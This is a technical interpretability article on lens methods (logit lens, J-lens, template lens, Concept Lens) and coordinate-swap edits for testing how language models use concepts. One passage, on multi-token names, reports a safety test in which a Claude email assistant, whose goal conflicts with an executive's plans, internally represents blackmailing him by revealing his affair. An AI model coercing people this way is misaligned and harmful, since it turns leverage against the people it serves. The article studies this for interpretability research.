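Barez and colleagues group the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens with methods that mainly show what can be decoded from an activation, rather than how the model uses it. This is right as a description of readouts, but the logit lens can also be useful for intervention. The logit-lens direction made Gemma say a chosen word next nearly every time from the first quarter of the network onwards, while the J-lens direction did not. When used to change the facts the model works with at later tokens, the logit-lens direction did poorly on countries and somewhat better on two-hop prompts.

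How much a logit-lens control reveals about a learned direction depends on the edit. If pushing a learned direction at the last token produces the expected word, it has only matched what a row of $W_U$ can do from about layer 7. The J-lens itself would fail to beat the logit lens on this test through most of Gemma, but that wouldn't make its directions worthless. A swap at an earlier token is a more relevant test of whether the model computes with a concept. However, the logit lens is a weak baseline there, so the margin over it overstates the evidence for the learned direction.

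### Making the comparison fair

The gap between 73% and 2% may also exaggerate the difference between the two directions, because the edits may not have been the same size. The pushes were equal in size by construction, but the size of a swap depends on how much of the old word the activation contains along the direction being used.

An activation of length 100 might have a component along "France" of 2 for the J-lens and 0.5 for the logit lens. With s = 2, and old and new directions at right angles, the J-lens swap removes 2 along the old direction and adds 4 along the new one, a displacement of √20, or about 4.5. The logit-lens swap removes 0.5 and adds 1, a displacement of about 1.1. The J-lens edit is four times as long, so it could have a larger effect because of its size rather than its direction. Zahedi and colleagues report that their J-lens swaps moved activations by 1 to 5% of their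 length, but they give no such figure for the logit lens, and they matched the random edit only to the J-lens swap.

Rescaling the edits so that every method moves the activation the same distance would fix this problem. It would be better still to run each method at several edit lengths and compare how the effects change with length, since any single length may favor one method. This comparison would also help show whether logit-lens swaps work only because the logit-lens and J-lens directions overlap. At layer 20 the cosine between the two directions is 0.31, so a logit-lens edit has to be about 3.2 times as long as a J-lens edit to move the activation equally far along the J-lens direction. If logit-lens swaps matched the effect of J-lens swaps only at that length, their effect would probably come from the overlap alone, but if they matched it at a much shorter length, the logit-lens direction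 would have an effect of its own.

Both methods also have to edit the same token positions. In the Gemma prompts, changing the country's own token has no effect after layer 21 or 22, because attention has already carried its information to later tokens. If a researcher edits the country token with one method and the last token with another, any difference in results will mostly reflect the choice of token. The simplest solution is to run every method at each plausible position, and at all positions together.

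The researcher should choose the best layer for each method separately, using different items from those used for the final score. Scoring both methods at the layer where one does best favours that method, and the logit lens's rates of 2% and 16% have this weakness. Choosing the best layer on the test items can also inflate a method's score by chance. Suppose a method's true success rate is 5% at each of 34 layers, and the researcher tests 25 items. If the layers were independent, at least one would show a success rate of 16% or more about 69% of the time. Real layers are not independent, so the problem is usually smaller. Zahedi and colleagues checked for it by choosing the layer on a random half of their pairs and scoring the other half. Over 20 such splits, their rates changed by at most 5 percentage points.

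The same rule applies to every other setting. Gurnee and colleagues compared five recipes for the J-lens, each with both the mean and the median. Results were fairly consistent, but ignoring the edit's effect on attention patterns could increase the effect of ablations. The logit lens has no such options, so choosing the best J-lens recipe on the test items means comparing the best of ten J-lens variants with a single logit-lens version.

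The final normalisation multiplies each entry of h by a gain before the unembedding, so the direction that most raises a word's score is its row of $W_U$ with each entry multiplied by the matching gain. If the gains vary a lot, using the plain row makes the control weaker than it could be.

### The answer's own direction as a control

Researchers can't use the row of $W_U$ for "ant" to test whether a learned "ant" direction partly contains the answer, "6". They need a separate control that swaps the directions of the two answers, "8" and "6", at the same layers.

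Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the J-lens study. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and worked on it with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia.

Nanda describes how a swap could succeed without any two-step reasoning. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The output direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. The model could then detect something French and, in parallel, a request for a capital city, and add the two directions. Replacing the "France" direction with another country's would change the answer, even though the model never identified France and then looked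 up its capital.

If this alternative fully explained the results, swapping the answers should work about as well as swapping the intermediates, and in the same layers. But in Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of intermediates took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swaps of answers. Nanda considers this good evidence against the alternative, at least for Claude.

Nanda's own results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, are more mixed. The team fitted a J-lens on 25 sequences and wrote new prompts for the six task types. They compared J-lens swaps of the English intermediate with three controls: the logit-lens direction for the same word, the direction for its Chinese equivalent, and the direction for the answer. They measured the change in the probability of the new correct answer. The multilingual result replicated for both reading and editing, and Nanda also counts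 the typo and association tasks as successes. Multihop recall at first seemed to show a weak effect, but swapping the answer was strictly better than swapping the intermediate. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate.

Nanda suspects that the multihop facts Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. For the poetry and arithmetic results, he suggests experimenter error or a weaker model. These explanations are reasonable but still guesses, and the case for the J-lens in Claude rests mostly on multihop recall. A better test would use facts whose answers have no such simple relation to the intermediate, such as the number of legs an animal has.

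He also expects J-lens vectors to be less reliable for editing than for reading. Ablating a vector that only approximates the concept's direction will remove only part of the concept. Increasing the edit's strength to compensate also adds more of the vector's error to the activation. So a learned direction can perform worse than a control even when the model uses the concept that direction was meant to capture.

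### Splitting a learned direction

Lens vectors can also serve as a control in another way. Instead of testing a learned direction against a lens vector, a researcher can take the learned direction apart and test the pieces. One piece is the part that a few lens vectors can rebuild, and the other is whatever remains:

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i v_i + r, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

Here p is the learned direction, the $v_i$ are lens vectors, and r is the remainder. The limit on k is essential because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations without a limit could rebuild almost any direction and leave no remainder.

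Suppose p is (1, 3) and the only lens vector is (1, 0). The lens part is (1, 0), which accounts for 10% of the squared length of p, and the remainder is (0, 3), which accounts for 90%. If later layers use only the first coordinate, p affects the output only through the lens part, so editing along the lens part would change the output and editing along the remainder would not.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried this on verbal report. They told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. For each item, they took a learned concept vector, the difference of means from the "Tell me about" prompts, and split it using k = 16 J-lens vectors. The lens part accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They then swapped the model's chosen item for another from the same category, using edits of equal magnitude, and checked whether the new item reached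 the model's top five outputs.

| Direction of the swap | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the lens directions. When the researchers repeated the remainder swap while clamping the relevant lens coordinates (holding them at their unedited values at every position and layer), the effect fell to zero. They found the same pattern when they planted a concept in the user's turn and asked the model what it detected. The lens part led the model to report the concept nearly as often as the J-lens vectors did, while the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

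The lens part's small share of the variance is weak evidence on its own, because in a space of 5,000 dimensions the best 16 of 100,000 random vectors would capture about 5% of an arbitrary direction. The evidence comes from the edits, which scale both parts to the same length. A part with 6 to 7% of the variance has about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so this scaling enlarges the lens part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison shows that the lens part has a far stronger effect per unit of length, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural size.

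A more basic reason for caution is that this task requires the model to say the concept's name, and the J-lens consists of directions that make the model say words. We should therefore expect the lens part to have some advantage.

The two-hop version avoids this problem because the concept never appears in the output. For each of 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activations on those prompts and subtracted the mean over all intermediate concepts. Varying the clues and questions makes the probe for "China" less likely to also represent, say, "Beijing". The researchers split each probe with k = 25, which put roughly 10 to 15% of its variance into the lens part, and counted how often a swap made the new concept's answer the model's top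 output.

| Direction of the swap | New answer on top |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| Lens part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

The paper describes no rescaling for these swaps. Without rescaling, swapping the remainder would probably have moved the activation further than swapping the lens part, because the remainder holds most of the probe's variance. A difference in size is therefore unlikely to explain why swapping the lens part had a larger effect.

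Despite the drop from 28% to 6%, the remainder may still affect the answer partly without going through the lens coordinates. Suppose the new answer needs 4 units to overtake the old one, and the remainder supplies 2.5 directly and 2.5 through the lens coordinates. The total is 5, so the answer flips. Clamping the coordinates leaves only the direct 2.5, so the answer stays the same even though half of the effect was direct. The 6% shows that the direct effect is rarely enough by itself to flip the answer.

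The probe's lens part and the J-lens vectors tie at about 60%, so the labelled prompts added nothing to these edits. Gurnee and colleagues report a similar tie for another learned direction, the template lens. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a given word, averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next, and adjusted for how activations normally vary. This takes a few hundred forward passes per word. For concepts named by a single token, template swaps did slightly better than J-lens swaps on one set of prompts and slightly worse on another. The extra work is worthwhile for names that take several tokens.

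All of these splits used J-lens vectors, so they don't show whether logit-lens vectors, the rows of $W_U$, would have done as well. Running the same split with logit-lens vectors would need no new fitting. The result might be much the same in the upper layers, where the two lenses' vectors are similar. If the logit-lens part still accounted for most of a probe's effect between layers 38 and 58, where the logit lens often misses the concept, much less of the original result could be attributed to the J-lens.

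## How a pairwise coordinate swap works

To exchange "spider" for "ant" in an activation h, a researcher must first measure how much of each word's lens vector h contains. The coordinate swap does this by finding two coordinates, the amounts by which to scale the lens vectors so that their sum is as close as possible to h. Taking the inner product of h with each lens vector can give the wrong amounts because, as *J-Space* points out, lens vectors for different words need not be at right angles. If the two overlap, an activation that contains only "spider" will also have a positive inner product with "ant".

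*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a three-step procedure. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the lens vectors of the source concept ("spider") and the target concept ("ant") at some layer, and let $V$ be the matrix with columns $v_s$ and $v_t$.

1. Compute the coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$. Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of V, equal to $(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ as long as the two vectors don't lie on one line. Its output is a pair of numbers, $c_s$ and $c_t$.
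2. Exchange the two entries, so that $\sigma(c) = (c_t, c_s)$.
3. Add the resulting change to the activation: $h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$.

The part of h at right angles to both vectors stays as it was. Multiplying out the last step shows how narrow the edit is:

$$h' - h = (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

The swap involves two concepts but moves h along a single line, from $v_s$ to $v_t$. It always removes "spider" and adds "ant" in the same proportion, so a researcher can't tell from a successful swap whether the removal or the addition caused the effect. Finding out would require making each change separately.

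The distance the swap moves h depends on the difference between the two coordinates. If h contains neither concept, or equal amounts of both, the swap does nothing. If h contains more "ant" than "spider", the swap makes the activation more spider-like instead.

### A worked example

Suppose $v_s$ and $v_t$ both have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.5, and their inner products with h are 3 and 1. For unit vectors with cosine ρ and inner products a and b, the pseudoinverse gives

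$$c_s = \frac{a - \rho b}{1 - \rho^2}, \qquad c_t = \frac{b - \rho a}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The coordinates are therefore 2.5/0.75 ≈ 3.33 for "spider" and −0.5/0.75 ≈ −0.67 for "ant". The "ant" coordinate is negative even though the inner product with "ant" is 1, because the 3.33 units of "spider" already contribute 1.67 to that inner product.

The coordinates differ by 4, and $v_t - v_s$ happens to have length 1, so the displacement has length 4. It changes the inner product with "spider" by 4 × (0.5 − 1) = −2, from 3 to 1, and raises the inner product with "ant" from 1 to 3.

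Without the pseudoinverse, the edit would be too small. Using the inner products as if they were coordinates gives a displacement of (3 − 1)($v_t - v_s$), which has length 2 and leaves both inner products at 2, so the activation would end up halfway between the two concepts.

In three dimensions, the vectors could be $v_s$ = (1, 0, 0) and $v_t$ = (0.5, 0.87, 0), with h = (3, −0.58, 5). The swap turns h into (1, 2.89, 5). The third number, which stands for everything else in the activation, doesn't change, and the length of h stays at 5.86.

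The length stays the same for any pair of unit vectors. Let u be the vector $v_t - v_s$ scaled to length 1. The swap is then

$$h' = h - 2(h\cdot u)\,u$$

This formula is a reflection that reverses the component of h along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged, like a mirror halfway between "spider" and "ant". A reflection preserves the length of h, which is useful because most models rescale h before each attention block and MLP. If an edit made h longer, the rescaling would weaken all the other content in h, and any change in the answer might come from that instead of the swap.

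Lens vectors are rows of $W_U J_l$, so their lengths can differ. If $v_t$ were twice as long as $v_s$ and at right angles to it, swapping the coordinates would turn a component of $3v_s$ into $3v_t$, doubling the length of the concept component in the activation. Scaling both vectors to length 1 before the swap prevents this.

### The strength of a swap and its size

A factor α sets the strength of the swap:

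$$h' = h + \alpha\,(c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

At α = 1 the coordinates change places, and at α = 0.5 they become equal. At α = 2 the activation in the example moves by 8 units, the inner products become −1 and 5, and the length of h rises from 5.86 to 8.14. The activation now contains more "ant" than it originally contained "spider". A swap at α = 2 is an exchange followed by a further push of the same size, so it is weaker evidence than an ordinary swap about the values the model normally works with.

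For unit vectors, the size of the edit is

$$\lVert h' - h\rVert = \alpha\,\lvert a - b\rvert\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

Everything in this formula except α depends on the lens. Suppose a second lens assigns different directions to "spider" and "ant", with a cosine of 0.1 and inner products of 0.8 and 0.4 with the same activation. Its swap at α = 1 has length 0.4 × √(2/0.9), or about 0.6, compared with 4 for the first lens. Each swap exactly exchanges its own lens's readings for the two words, but the first lens's edit is almost seven times as long as the second's.

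Gurnee and colleagues set α to 1 for every lens when they compared swaps along J-lens, logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors, so the J-lens's higher success rate may partly reflect longer edits. Raising α for the other lenses would equalise the lengths, but their swaps would no longer exchange the two inner products. In the example, the second lens would need α = 6.7, which would change its inner products from 0.8 and 0.4 to about −1.9 and 3.1. Neither comparison is entirely fair, but readers can see how much the choice matters if a study reports both α and the displacement.

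### Replacing a word without an exchange

The edit that Zahedi and colleagues call a swap, which removes the old word's component and adds s times its size along the new word, uses the inner product with the old word instead of coordinates. It takes no account of how much of the new word the activation already contains. Applied to the example above, the two kinds of edit give these results:

| Edit | Displacement | Inner product with "spider" | Inner product with "ant" |
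|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Coordinate swap, α = 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Coordinate swap, α = 2 | 8 | −1 | 5 |
| Replacement, s = 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Replacement, s = 2 | 5.2 | 3 | 5.5 |

At s = 2 the edit leaves the inner product with "spider" unchanged. It removes 3 units of "spider", but the 6 units of "ant" it adds raise the inner product by 3, because the two vectors have a cosine of 0.5. This effect would be smaller if the vectors were nearly at right angles.

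One practical advantage of the replacement edit is that it always adds a positive amount of the new word, because it uses the absolute size of the old component, whereas a coordinate swap can add a negative amount. But s and α aren't interchangeable, so success rates at s = 2 and α = 2 shouldn't be compared as if the edits were equally strong.

### Copying the whole activation

A pairwise coordinate swap requires only two words. Copying activations doesn't require a concept direction, but it does require a second prompt about ants, with tokens that line up with those of the first.

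A copy also carries over everything else in the activation, and what that includes depends on the layer. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used this to find out at which of its 32 layers Llama 2 7B, an open model, computes each part of a translation. In their main example, one prompt is to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another is to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 such pairs of prompts.

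When the last token's activation was copied at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Copying at layers 12 to about 16 changed the answer to "lemon" in Italian, and copying at later layers changed it to "book" in Italian. So at layer 14, for example, the last token's activation already determines the output language but not yet the word. Copying only at layer 20 would have changed both at once, and wouldn't have shown that they are determined at different layers.

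To change only the word, Dumas and colleagues moved the edit to the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced its activation at a chosen layer and all later layers, because the last token of the prompt seemed to pick up the concept over several layers. The model then gave "book" in Chinese if the first replaced layer was layer 15 or earlier. Replacing the activation with an average over five prompts, each with the same concept but different languages, worked even better. Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common and dilutes the rest, so this edit comes closer to changing a single concept than copying the activation from one prompt does.

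A copy brings in everything the model computed at that position for the new concept, so Zahedi and colleagues use it as a ceiling for edits to a single activation. On a separate set of 20 pairs per task, their J-lens replacement achieved 79% of the copy's effect at the same layer for countries and 62% for products. The copy also helps explain failed swaps. If the copy fails too, later layers no longer read the concept from that position, so the failed swap isn't evidence against the direction. If the copy succeeds, the model does use something at that position, and either the direction missed it or the edit was too small.

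A swap can work more often than copying the whole activation, because a copy supplies the new concept only at its ordinary strength and a swap can exceed that. On the two-hop questions about state capitals, replacing the state "Texas" at the word "Dallas", using s = 4, worked as often as copying the whole activation from a prompt about Oakland. Replacing the city "Dallas" with "Oakland" worked in only 65% of pairs. For cities outside the United States, replacing the city worked in 85% of pairs and replacing the country in 98%. The later layers evidently depend more on the state or country at that position than on the city's name.

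### Choosing the position

The Dallas prompt also shows how using a readout to choose the position can go wrong. In Gemma 3 4B, the J-lens shows "Texas" both at the "Dallas" token from about layer 6 and at the last token from layer 23. Copying the activation at the "Dallas" token changes the answer only up to layer 24, while copying it at the last token changes the answer only from layer 25 on.

Even from layer 25 on, swapping "Texas" at the last token gives the new state's capital in at most 8% of pairs, and in at most 22% for the prompts about other countries. On the Dallas prompt, the model outputs "California" instead. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from "Texas" at the city token, and that "Texas" at the last token is readable but not used to compute the capital. Copying the activation at the last token does work in late layers, presumably because the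 copied activation also contains the new capital.

In most of their experiments, Gurnee and colleagues avoid choosing token positions by swapping at all of them. This also swaps any copies of the concept that attention has carried to other tokens, which could otherwise restore the original answer. The swap changes an activation only slightly if it contains little of either concept, whereas a push of fixed size would disturb every token equally. But swapping at every position can't show where the model uses the concept.

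### Choosing the layers, and clamping

The swap is usually applied across a band of layers in the middle of the network. In Claude, Gurnee and colleagues place the useful range from about layer 38 to layer 92, with layers numbered as percentages of depth. The lens vectors carry little meaning before this range and mainly control the next word after it, so swapping "spider" for "ant" in those later layers would do more to make the model say "ant" than to change its count of legs.

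A swap at one layer may not last, because later layers can recompute "spider" from other tokens or from parts of h that the swap left alone. Repeating a plain swap at every layer in the band doesn't solve this, because a second reflection undoes the first. If h and the lens vectors barely changed between layers, the activation would switch back and forth between the two concepts. At α = 2 the result would be worse. Each application multiplies the difference between the coordinates by 1 − 2α, or −3, so after five layers the difference would be 243 times its original size.

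Clamping solves this problem. The researcher records the two coordinates at each layer of an unedited run, then holds them at the exchanged values throughout the band in the edited run. If "spider" and "ant" had coordinates of 3.33 and −0.67 at one layer and 4 and 0 at the next, clamping would set them to −0.67 and 3.33 and then to 0 and 4, whatever the intervening layer did. (When the remainder of a probe was under test, the clamp held the coordinates at their unedited values instead, to keep the concept from changing.)

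Clamping also overrides any update a layer makes to the two concepts, including one that would have corrected the edit. It therefore hides the model's ability to recover from a disturbance, which is part of how the model ordinarily works. A swap clamped at every position and across many layers is also a much larger intervention than an edit to one activation, even if each displacement is small. The Claude and Gemma rates therefore measure different things.

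### Swaps that change an intermediate concept

The change from 8 to 6 in the spider prompt came from a swap clamped at every position. Other examples in the study suggest that a swap does more than raise the score of the word it inserts. In one, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and asked it to complete the couplet. The J-lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." After they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which the model has to choose based on the rhyme it has planned.

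The same test is stricter with arithmetic. In "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate values are 21 and 42. Swapping 42 for 63 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 made 133 the top answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both swaps inserted the same number, so a fixed association between "63" and some answer can't explain the results. The later layers must have applied different remaining steps to each intermediate. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

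But the swap didn't work for every number in the sum. Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, and swapping 7 raised the expected answer's probability without making it the top answer. The first addition therefore seems to take place along directions that the J-lens doesn't identify.

To swap several pairs at once, the method adds columns to V and exchanges the coordinates within each pair. The displacement then no longer has to lie along one line. When Sonnet 4.5 read a question in Chinese asking for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

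In the systematic test on 50 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues drew each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The success rates were 54% on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If each prompt supplied one trial, that gap is only eight prompts and could be chance, so it may not mean that larger models rely more on these directions.

### One swap, several questions

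If the "France" direction represents the country itself, the same swap should change the answer to any question that depends on the country. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. They made the same edit for every question, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent. If the direction had represented only "Paris", the swap would have changed only the answer about the capital.

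They then repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts and four questions. Four concepts give 12 ordered pairs of source and target, so there were 48 trials per category and 192 in all. The target's answer ranked first in 76 trials at α = 1 and in 101 at α = 2.

At α = 1, 40% of swaps succeeded overall, but the rate varied widely by category. Swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps of number words in none. Months and animals together had 34 successes in 96 trials, most of them for months. "One swap serves many questions" therefore describes countries well in this test, but not animals. The failure with number words cannot be generalized to all numbers, given the results with 21 and 42.

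When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the target's answer often appeared further down the ranking. Zahedi and colleagues also found that failed edits left the original answer in place. This pattern suggests that the edit moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough. The extra successes at α = 2 support that explanation, but they don't show that the model ordinarily uses the concept at double strength.

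*JLence*, a developer's replication on a Mac with small open models, also found that one swap from France to China changed the model's answers for capital, language, continent and currency. On Gemma 2 9B, the probability of "Paris" was 0.45 before the swap, and that of "Beijing" was 0.42 after it. The developer then applied the same swap to a prompt about Germany, where the capital should have stayed Berlin. "Beijing" remained at about 0.005 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose to 0.72 on Gemma 2 9B, so the edit was not specific to France in that model.

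The displacement formula shows how such a leak can arise. Suppose the cosine between "Germany" and "France" is 0.5, and each has a cosine of 0.3 with "China". An activation that contains only "Germany" then has a larger inner product with "France" than with "China", so the swap moves it towards "China". The displacement is (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 29%, of that for an activation containing the same amount of "France". If the swap is strong enough, this smaller displacement could still change the answer.

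### Why the concept's strength predicts success

Gurnee and colleagues could largely predict from the unedited run which swaps would succeed. For each source concept, they computed the cosine between the activation and the concept's lens vector, averaged over the token that names the concept and the position where they read the answer. They call this average the concept's workspace loading. Swaps had more effect when the loading was higher. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

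One explanation is that the model relies on a lens direction only when the concept is strongly present along it. Swapping the coordinates will have no effect if the model represents small numbers elsewhere or doesn't need to represent them for these questions.

However, part of the relationship follows from the edit. The size of a swap is proportional to the difference between the two inner products, which is small when the source is weakly present. For example, suppose an activation has length 100 and an "ant" coordinate of zero, and the unit vectors for "spider" and "ant" have a cosine of 0.2. If the cosine between the activation and "spider" is 0.10, the inner products with "spider" and "ant" are 10 and 2, and the swap moves the activation by 12.6. If the cosine is 0.01, the inner products are 1 and 0.2, and the swap moves the activation by 1.3. The second swap would probably have less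 effect even if the model relied on both directions equally.

Separating these explanations requires swaps of equal length for concepts with different loadings. If swaps of number words then worked as well as swaps of countries, the small size of the original edits would explain the earlier failures. If they still failed, the lens directions for number words would be the more likely problem. Doubling α is only a rough substitute, because it doubles the displacement for every concept and so leaves the ratio between strongly and weakly loaded concepts unchanged.

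## Concepts that one token does not name

Each lens vector corresponds to a token in the vocabulary, not to a concept. This distinction hardly matters for "spider", because one token names the concept and rarely means anything else. When a concept has no such token, as is true of many, swapping lens vectors can leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses the concept, because the swapped vectors don't represent it.

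### Names that take several tokens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a safety test in which a Claude model works as an email assistant. The model learns that an executive whose plans conflict with its assigned goal is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so it has no lens vector. The J-lens readout shows "black" and "ext" instead, the second presumably from "extortion". On a prompt that requires the model to think of photosynthesis, the closest J-lens token is "phot". Barez and colleagues point out that "photo" alone in a readout could just as well come from "photoperiodism", the response of living things to the length of the day.

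When a readout shows only the first token of a concept, people can often fill in the rest from the prompt. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", the intermediate concept is "black hole", and "black" ranked eighth in the J-lens readout. When they gave five open models the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept exactly in 89.9% of cases. But this completion relies on the prompt, since anyone who has just read about gravity and light will follow "black" with "hole", whether or not the activation contains anything more specific than "black".

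An edit that uses one token's vector cannot single out one of the concepts that share the token. The vector for "black", for example, is the same for black holes, black coffee and blackmail. Even when the token is unambiguous, the edit may fail. The model in the Claude study answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, does not change the answer to "German". Ambiguity is unlikely to be the reason, since "beeth" begins almost nothing except "Beethoven". It is more likely that the vector for "beeth" mainly helps the model start writing the name, and that the model represents the composer along other directions.

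Combining the tokens doesn't solve the problem either. Gurnee and colleagues found that averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens did not improve the readouts. A sum or an average also ignores order, so it gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector, as Gong and colleagues note.

They measured this loss using words whose correct vector is known. They took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models, split each in two ("airport" into "air" and "port"), and tried to recover the whole word's J-lens vector from the pieces. Of the 500 whole-word vectors, the one closest to the average of the two pieces' vectors was the correct one for 23 to 67% of words, depending on the model. Their own method, Concept Lens, reached 98% or more in every model. It puts the split word into a prompt that asks the model to remember a concept, then adds a neutral sentence about the capital of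 France. It reads the activations on that sentence, after the model has had a chance to combine the pieces, and subtracts their usual values.

### The template lens

The J-lens can't simply be extended to longer names. The probability of a whole word depends on the probability of its second token after its first, and the first token has to be in the text before anyone can measure that. The template lens avoids this problem by using passages that stop just before the word. Gurnee and colleagues collected such passages for about 12,700 common words. The template vector for a word w at layer l is

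$$t_w = (\Sigma_l + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average activation at the end of the passages for $w$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma_l$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages. Subtracting $\mu$ centres the vector. Multiplying by the inverse covariance whitens it, which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. The small number $\lambda$ prevents directions with almost no variance from dominating.

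Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the average for "blackmail" differs from the overall average by (2, 1). Setting λ to 0 gives a template vector of (0.5, 4). The first coordinate shifts more, but its shift of 2 is one standard deviation, while the second coordinate's shift of 1 is two standard deviations. Setting λ to 0.25 gives a vector of about (0.47, 2).

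The template lens is thus a whitened difference of means. Its resemblance to the J-lens comes from Stein's lemma, which applies if activations x follow a Gaussian distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$$

Let g(x) be the probability that w comes next. The left side is the average effect of a small change in x on that probability, which is close to what the J-lens measures for a single token. The g(x) on the right gives more weight to activations that precede w, so the expectation equals the overall probability of w times $\mu_w - \mu$. The right side is therefore the template vector multiplied by a constant. Gurnee and colleagues offer the lemma only as motivation because its assumptions, like those of the similar result by Yan and colleagues, don't hold exactly in a real model.

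The comparison of the two lenses used 126 multihop prompts, whose intermediate concepts ranged from one to four tokens, and 112 swaps, 53 with single-token concepts and 59 with longer ones. In both readouts and swaps, the J-lens's performance fell sharply as the concept names got longer, while the template lens's stayed roughly constant. The two lenses performed about equally on single-token concepts, so the template vectors are not simply stronger everywhere. Swapping the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a prompt about Beethoven.

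The template lens has several faults:

- In early layers it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does and probably for the same reason.
- A few words rank near the top on many texts to which they have no relevance. Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the vocabulary, and concede that this is not a principled solution.
- At the final layer, the model's next word was among the top ten in only 67% of cases, even when the vocabulary contained it.
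- It can show only words that someone chose in advance.

That last limit was serious when Gong and colleagues rebuilt the template lens for their five open models. Even after they tripled the vocabulary to 38,400 entries, it contained only 25.7% of the intermediate concepts in their 2,400 prompts. When they supplied the missing concepts, the template lens ranked the correct concept in its top ten on 68 to 81% of prompts.

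Its swaps did much worse. Gong and colleagues counted a swap as clean if the new answer entered the model's top ten and the old answer dropped out. The ranges in this table cover the five models.

| Edit | Clean swaps |
|---|---|
| Concept Lens, old concept removed and new one added | 16–59% |
| Concept Lens, new concept added only | 7–55% |
| Concept Lens, old concept removed only | 1–2% |
| Template lens, old concept removed and new one added | 1–10% |
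| Random directions of matched size | 1–2% |

The low template-lens rates are hard to reconcile with the results on Claude. Different models, prompts and swap procedures could explain the gap, but Gong and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, so an independent replication would be useful. The table also reports the two halves of a swap separately. Removing the old concept rarely produced the new answer. Adding the new concept often did, but it left the old answer in the top ten more often than the full replacement did.

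Phrases are also a problem because nobody can list them all in advance. Gurnee and colleagues trained one model to turn phrases into template vectors and another, the oracle lens, to propose phrases whose vectors add up to a given activation. In the email test, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" where the J-lens showed only "black". The reconstructions accounted for 31% of the variance of the whitened activations, so the proposed phrases left out most of an activation's content.

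### One token with several meanings

A single token may also name too many concepts. When Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for opposites and French translations, swaps along lens vectors rarely worked, but copying the word's whole activation usually did. The activation therefore contains information needed for these tasks that the lens vectors do not capture.

The J-lens readouts support the same conclusion. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranks the country first or second from layer 1 onwards. At the words in the other two tasks, it ranks the word itself only about 200th at layer 4. WordNet, a database of English word meanings, lists 24 senses for "flat" and one for "decorative". Words with more senses tend to rank worse, with a correlation of 0.45 for the opposites and 0.71 for the translations.

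Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging in $J_l$. In any one context, some direction at layer l leads to the word. The lens vector averages these directions over many contexts, so it keeps what they have in common and loses what differs. Suppose a word has m equally common meanings whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Their average has a cosine of 1/√m with each direction, which is 0.5 for four meanings and about 0.2 for 24.

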